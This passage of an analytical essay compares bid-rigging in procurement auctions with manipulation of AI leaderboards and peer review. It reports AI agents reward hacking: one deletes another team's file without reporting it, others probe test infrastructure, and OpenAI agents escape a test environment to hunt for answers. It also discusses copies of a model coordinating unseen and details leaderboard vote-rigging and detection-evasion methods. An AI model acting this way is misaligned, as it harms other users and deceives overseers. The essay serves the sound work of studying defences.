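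*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes that AI agents should be certified before they make market decisions. Regulators could test an agent in ways they can't test a sales manager, for instance by returning it to the same auction many times and changing one rival bid. But the experiments with different instructions and histories show that one test would prove little. An agent that passed with one set of instructions might collude after its owner changed a sentence in them or gave it a few years of old bids.

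## Coordinated manipulation compared with a single system gaming its score

Researchers who study reward hacking usually ask whether one AI system can game its own score. A scoring rule can withstand every such attempt and still fail when several participants act together or when one participant uses several names.

### Lying alone, lying together and using false names

Suppose participant *i* knows its true cost *t*ᵢ but may report some other figure *r*ᵢ. Let *r*₋ᵢ stand for everyone else's reports and *u*ᵢ for the participant's payoff. A rule is strategy-proof if

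*u*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ, *r*₋ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*r*ᵢ, *r*₋ᵢ)

for every possible *r*ᵢ and *r*₋ᵢ, so that nobody gains by lying alone. Under a group strategy-proof rule, no group can gain by lying together either. A false-name-proof rule, as *False-name-proofness with Bid Withdrawal* (2012) defines it, is strategy-proof and also gives nobody a reason to submit extra bids under invented identities. Yokoo and co-authors analysed such bids in 2004 as a new kind of fraud in internet auctions.

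In a second-price procurement auction, the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid. The auction is strategy-proof, so no firm can gain by misstating its cost alone, but firms can gain by colluding. Suppose firms A, B and C have costs of 80, 85 and 100. If they all bid their costs, A wins, receives 85 and earns 5. A can't raise that payment alone, because B's bid sets it. But if B agrees to bid above 100, A receives 100 and earns 20, and can pay B 10 of that. A couldn't get the same result by adding a fake bidder, since an extra bid can never raise the price A receives.

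Shills become useful when the contract has several parts. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends the second-price auction to such contracts. It pays each winner what the lowest total cost would have been had that winner not bid, minus the other winners' bids. *VCG Under False-name Attacks* (2019) notes that VCG is truthful only if each bidder submits one bid under its own name. Suppose firm A can do each half of a job for 40, and firm B offers to do the whole job for 100.

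| How A bids | Payment to A | A's profit |
|---|---|---|
| As one firm, 80 for the whole job | 100 | 20 |
| As two firms, 40 for each half | 60 + 60 = 120 | 40 |
| As two firms, 0 for each half | 100 + 100 = 200 | 120 |

Each shell company's low bid raises the payment to the other. The buyer pays 200 for a job that B would have done for 100.

A majority vote between two options has the opposite weakness to the second-price auction. No group can gain by voting against its real preference, but a voter with extra accounts can easily change the result.

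Protection against false names can be very expensive. For auctions in which a buyer assembles a team from *n* components, *False-name-proof Mechanisms for Hiring a Team* (2011) shows that the worst-case overpayment under any false-name-proof rule grows at least as fast as 2ⁿ. The 2012 paper considers a stronger attack, in which a bidder withdraws some of its false identities after seeing the result. Bidders in Russia's "battering ram" schemes do much the same when they refuse to sign the contract.

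### Gaming by a single system

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the tracker's reward-hacking test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

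InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. The highest rates were 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Such figures depend on what the examiners notice. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its measurements of cheating as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some cases.

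A developer that finds its model cheating can correct the score, for instance by counting the deleted file as a failure. It can then retrain the model on the corrected score, so that honest solutions earn more than shortcuts. It can also change the instructions. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of cybersecurity tasks and found that the strictest warning cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. Some of the remaining cheating moved from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure, and four models cheated more after the warning.

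Retraining changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it behaves. A public buyer can't make that kind of change to a bidding firm's managers or to the AI model that sets the firm's prices. It can correct its formula, as Spain's public works ministry did twice, but the bidders then decide how to respond. Bidders also learn something about which bids work from every published result.

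The important difference is who controls the system being scored, and a single developer may control many agents. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a security evaluation. OpenAI could still retrain the model behind them.

| | One input | Several inputs |
|---|---|---|
| The evaluator's owner can retrain the system | An agent deletes a file to finish its task | A developer's agents look for the answers together |
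| The owner cannot | A bidder tries prompt injection | A cartel rigs a tender; a voter uses many accounts |

### Rigging votes on a leaderboard

The clearest AI counterpart to a rigged tender is a rigged leaderboard. On Arena, a website previously known as Chatbot Arena and LMArena, a user types a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. It fits a score *s* to each model so that the chance of A beating B is as close as possible to what the votes show:

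chance that A beats B = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*s*B − *s*A)/400))

A ten-point lead means that A should win about 51.4% of the time, so a modest number of votes can separate neighbouring models.

An attacker first has to work out which models wrote the replies. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) describes a simple classifier that counts the words in a reply and can recognise a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy. The attacker then votes for that model whenever it appears. In a simulation based on 1.7 million real votes, lifting a model from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes, and lifting another from 129th to 125th took 381. The fifth-placed model appears in few matches, so the attacker would have to submit about 206,000 prompts to cast those 3,127 votes.

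Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, avoided this waste by voting in every match. If model B ranks just above the chosen model A, voting for any third model over B lowers B's score and helps A. With 20,000 votes, and assuming the attacker could identify every model, this strategy raised the chosen model by about ten places, compared with about four when voting only in matches that included it. The strategy still raised the chosen model by five or six places when that model never appeared in a match.

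Arena can make the attack expensive. The attacker's total cost is

(accounts needed × price of an account) + (prompts × cost per prompt) + cost of the classifier

Without any defences, the attacker's main expense is the classifier, at about $440. If each account could submit 100 prompts, 206,000 prompts would require 2,060 accounts. If Arena also rejected repeated prompts, the attacker might have to train a new classifier for each prompt at about $2.20, or some $450,000 in total. That estimate is probably too high, because on the real site Min and colleagues' classifier correctly identified the model behind 161 of 180 replies to prompts it had not seen before.

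Arena can also look for users whose votes differ from everyone else's. But when Min and colleagues' simulated attacker cast about 20% of its votes honestly, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attacker kept more than 85% of its gain in rank. The attacker gave up very little by adapting, much like the Japanese firms that submitted bids above the reserve price after learning about the near-tie test.

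One countermeasure in the 2025 paper on voting-based leaderboards is to publish slightly wrong scores, which exposes attackers who copy the public ranking to look normal. However, it also gives honest readers the wrong ranking.

### Adding models instead of votes

Leaderboards have an equivalent of the decoy bid. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that Arena's scoring method is in effect a Borda count, an election rule that gives a candidate one point for every candidate a voter ranks below it.

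Suppose three of five voters prefer model B to model A, so B wins by three points to two. Then somebody adds model C. The two voters who prefer A rank the models A, C, B, and the other three rank them B, A, C. A gets two points from each of its two supporters and one from each of the other three voters, for a total of seven, while B gets six. A now wins, although nobody has voted dishonestly or changed their mind about A and B.

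Fleisig and colleagues tested this on about 100,000 real votes covering 55 models. For each model, they found the competitor whose presence helped it most and added ten copies of that competitor. One model rose from 19th place to 4th, though most gained between one and seven places. They also tried choosing prompts that favour a model, such as prompts in a language it handles unusually well.

| Simulation | What the attacker adds | Change in rank |
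|---|---|---|
| *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* | 3,127 votes | 5th to 1st |
| Min and colleagues | 20,000 votes | About 10 places |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Up to 10,000 votes | Up to 20 places |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Ten copies of another model | Up to 15 places |
| Fleisig and colleagues | Votes, copies and chosen prompts | Up to 45 places |

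The gains are larger in the later study partly because its dataset is smaller. In that dataset, 10,000 votes are a tenth of the total, whereas 20,000 votes were little more than 1% in Min and colleagues' simulation.

The top position can be far more fragile than even these figures imply. Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that adding nine well-chosen votes to a set of 57,477, or reversing three, was enough to change the leader. So few changes were enough because the top two models were almost tied, and manipulation would have less effect on a leaderboard that showed them as tied. Across the datasets they studied, putting one model ahead of another by more than the margin of error took about 13 times as many changes.

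Who votes also matters. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang and co-authors, 2026) finds that rankings from MT-bench, another comparison of language models, are notably more robust than Arena's, probably because MT-bench uses expert judges and carefully constructed prompts. A leaderboard open to anyone lacks that protection but covers a much wider range of questions.

All of these attacks took place on copies of the voting records. In January 2025, Arena said it knew of no real attempt to rig its votes.

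### Submitting many versions and keeping the best

Developers did use several identities on Arena in another way, which the rules allowed. They could test unreleased models under anonymous labels, then publish only the version that did best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (*The Leaderboard Illusion*, 2025) counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

Choosing the best score from many versions of a model inflates the result even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of roughly 20 points. With a margin that size, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 20 points too high.

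LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the two scores had overlapping margins of error, and that any developer could submit as many versions as it liked, capacity permitting. The overlap doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that publishes only its highest score is exploiting chance differences between equally good models. The point about equal access is fairer. Singh's team also had an interest in the dispute, since it included employees of Cohere, a smaller developer that competes on the same leaderboard.

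Private testing also helps developers learn what Arena's users like. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. In April 2025 Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

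Arena has since changed some of its rules. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), developers may still test several private versions and withdraw them, but Arena now marks a score from private testing as preliminary until the released model has collected enough new votes. A developer that lists a model before its public release must also confirm in writing that the listed and released models are identical.

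New votes should remove the part of the score that came from luck, since a lucky model is no more likely than any other to be lucky again, but they don't remove the advantage of having learned which style Arena's users prefer. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and setting a firm limit on private versions, perhaps three at a time.

### Reviewers who trade favours

Collusion at scientific conferences is closer to a traditional cartel, because the participants are separate people who need to trust one another. At large computer-science conferences, researchers review each other's papers without knowing who wrote them. Reviewers say which papers they would like to review, which is also called bidding, and software assigns the papers. *Combating Collusion Rings is Hard but Possible* (2021) describes rings of authors who reveal their papers to one another and give each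 other favourable reviews.

The simplest defence is to forbid review cycles, where A reviews B's paper and B reviews A's, or where a longer chain of reviews leads back to A. The AI conference AAAI discouraged the shortest cycles in 2021 without banning them completely. A ring of colluding reviewers could evade even a complete ban by returning the favour at another conference.

The rings are hard to find. *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) added artificial rings to two realistic sets of reviewer preferences and tested several detection methods. Every method missed some rings, including ones larger than any honest group whose members showed a similar interest in each other's papers. As with screens for bid rigging, honest participants can produce suspicious patterns. For example, specialists in a small field naturally want to read each other's work.

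*Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments* (Jecmen et al., 2020) proposes a defence that doesn't require identifying the manipulators. The organisers set a maximum probability that any reviewer gets any particular paper, then draw the assignments at random within that limit. If the limit is 50%, a reviewer who would have been certain to get a friend's paper gets it at most half the time. If the draws are independent, two colluding reviewers who each need the other's paper both succeed at most a quarter of the time.

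Randomising assignments sends some papers to less suitable reviewers. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) reports a measured loss in assignment quality of 5% to 15%. However, *A One-Size-Fits-All Approach to Improving Randomness in Paper Assignment* (2023) notes that organisers can also use the random assignments to compare different ways of matching papers with reviewers.

A ring can still try to improve its odds. The software compares a paper's text with a reviewer's past publications, so an author can add background sentences that resemble a friend's work, and the friend can edit their list of publications. A cap on the probability of a match limits how much this helps. Random assignment probably also weakens trust within a ring, because a member who fails to return a favour can say that the software never assigned them the paper.

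### How far the procurement evidence carries over

The case for applying lessons from procurement to AI evaluators rests on four premises about the opponent:

1. It controls several of the inputs.
2. It sees the results.
3. It changes its inputs in response.
4. It has to stop its own members from defecting.

The first premise clearly holds for leaderboards, where one person can own many accounts and one developer can submit many models. It matters most for rules that compare inputs with one another, and the lessons for those rules carry over almost unchanged. A decoy has the same effect on a relative score whether a builder or an AI developer submits it, because the effect depends on how the score is calculated, not on the submitter's psychology or legal position.

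Evaluators differ in whether they let an opponent see the results. Arena publishes its scores, as public buyers often publish bids. A company that uses a language model to sort job applications may tell applicants nothing, and a developer can keep an internal monitor's findings from the agents being monitored. Evidence from published tenders may overstate how quickly an opponent would learn when results are hidden.

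Adaptation is much better documented in procurement. Spain's cartel moved its cover bids on real contracts after the formula changed, while the vote-rigging attackers that evaded detection existed only in simulations. Developers did submit selectively, but Arena offered them that option, so their behavior shows that they respond to incentives, not that they would evade a ban.

The fourth premise is the weakest. A person with 2,000 accounts has no partners who might defect and nothing to gain from cheating, so the condition for loyalty in a cartel always holds. Policies that make members distrust each other, such as hiding losing bids or offering leniency, therefore have no effect. Even the main argument for safe tests, that a cartel can't use them to discipline its members, is much weaker because a single owner has nobody to discipline. Safe tests are still worth using to protect honest participants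 from false accusations.

Reviewer rings and separate companies that agree to promote each other's models both need loyalty, so more of the procurement evidence applies to them.

### Fines, copies and cheap experiments

Firms that rig bids face heavy fines, and a firm that wants to keep winning contracts can't easily abandon its name and record. An attacker whose leaderboard account is banned loses only the price of the account, which is less than it cost to set up a shill bidder in Turin. Punishing anonymous voters afterwards is therefore unlikely to deter them, so the evaluator has to make identities expensive or discard suspicious votes before counting them. Punishment is more likely to deter AI developers because they have reputations and customers, and Arena could criticise Meta by name.

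A more fundamental objection is that copies of one AI model might coordinate without meetings, payments or punishments. If two copies receive the same information and reason in the same way, each can predict what the other will do. Copies that pursue the same goal and don't care which of them the authority punishes would have no reason to compete to confess first in exchange for leniency. An investigator would also find no texts or notebooks, because the copies would not need to communicate.

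The evidence on AI bidders gives this objection only limited support so far. Xu and colleagues found a tiny correlation between the bids of two copies of the same model. Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents were also copies of one model, but each worked for its own firm, and they behaved more like rivals wary of a price war than like parts of a single system. Copies with a shared goal might behave quite differently, but experiments with competing bidders can't test that.

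Identical copies would also be easier to study than a cartel if the evaluator's owner has access to the model. The owner could test one copy with thousands of simulated leniency offers to learn how the others would probably respond, whereas a competition authority could not rerun Aceinsa's decision to confess. The owner would not have this access to an outsider's private model.

AI evaluators may be easier to manipulate than tenders because outsiders can experiment on them quickly. Suppose a bidder wants to know which of two wordings scores better. If the true difference is one point and scores vary with a standard deviation of five, the bidder needs about 400 scores for each wording to have a good chance of telling them apart. A bidder with access to the buyer's model could get all 800 scores in an afternoon, while one that learned only from monthly tenders would need more than 60 years.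 Limits on queries help only if the bidder can't open more accounts under false names.

Evidence from procurement probably understates the danger on this point. But easy experiments also help the evaluator's owner. An authority can't set up a cartel to test its screen, whereas researchers could rig a copy of Arena thousands of times without harming anyone. Two teams warned Arena in August and September 2024 that votes could be rigged, before it knew of any real attack, and it began adding logins and more bot checks.
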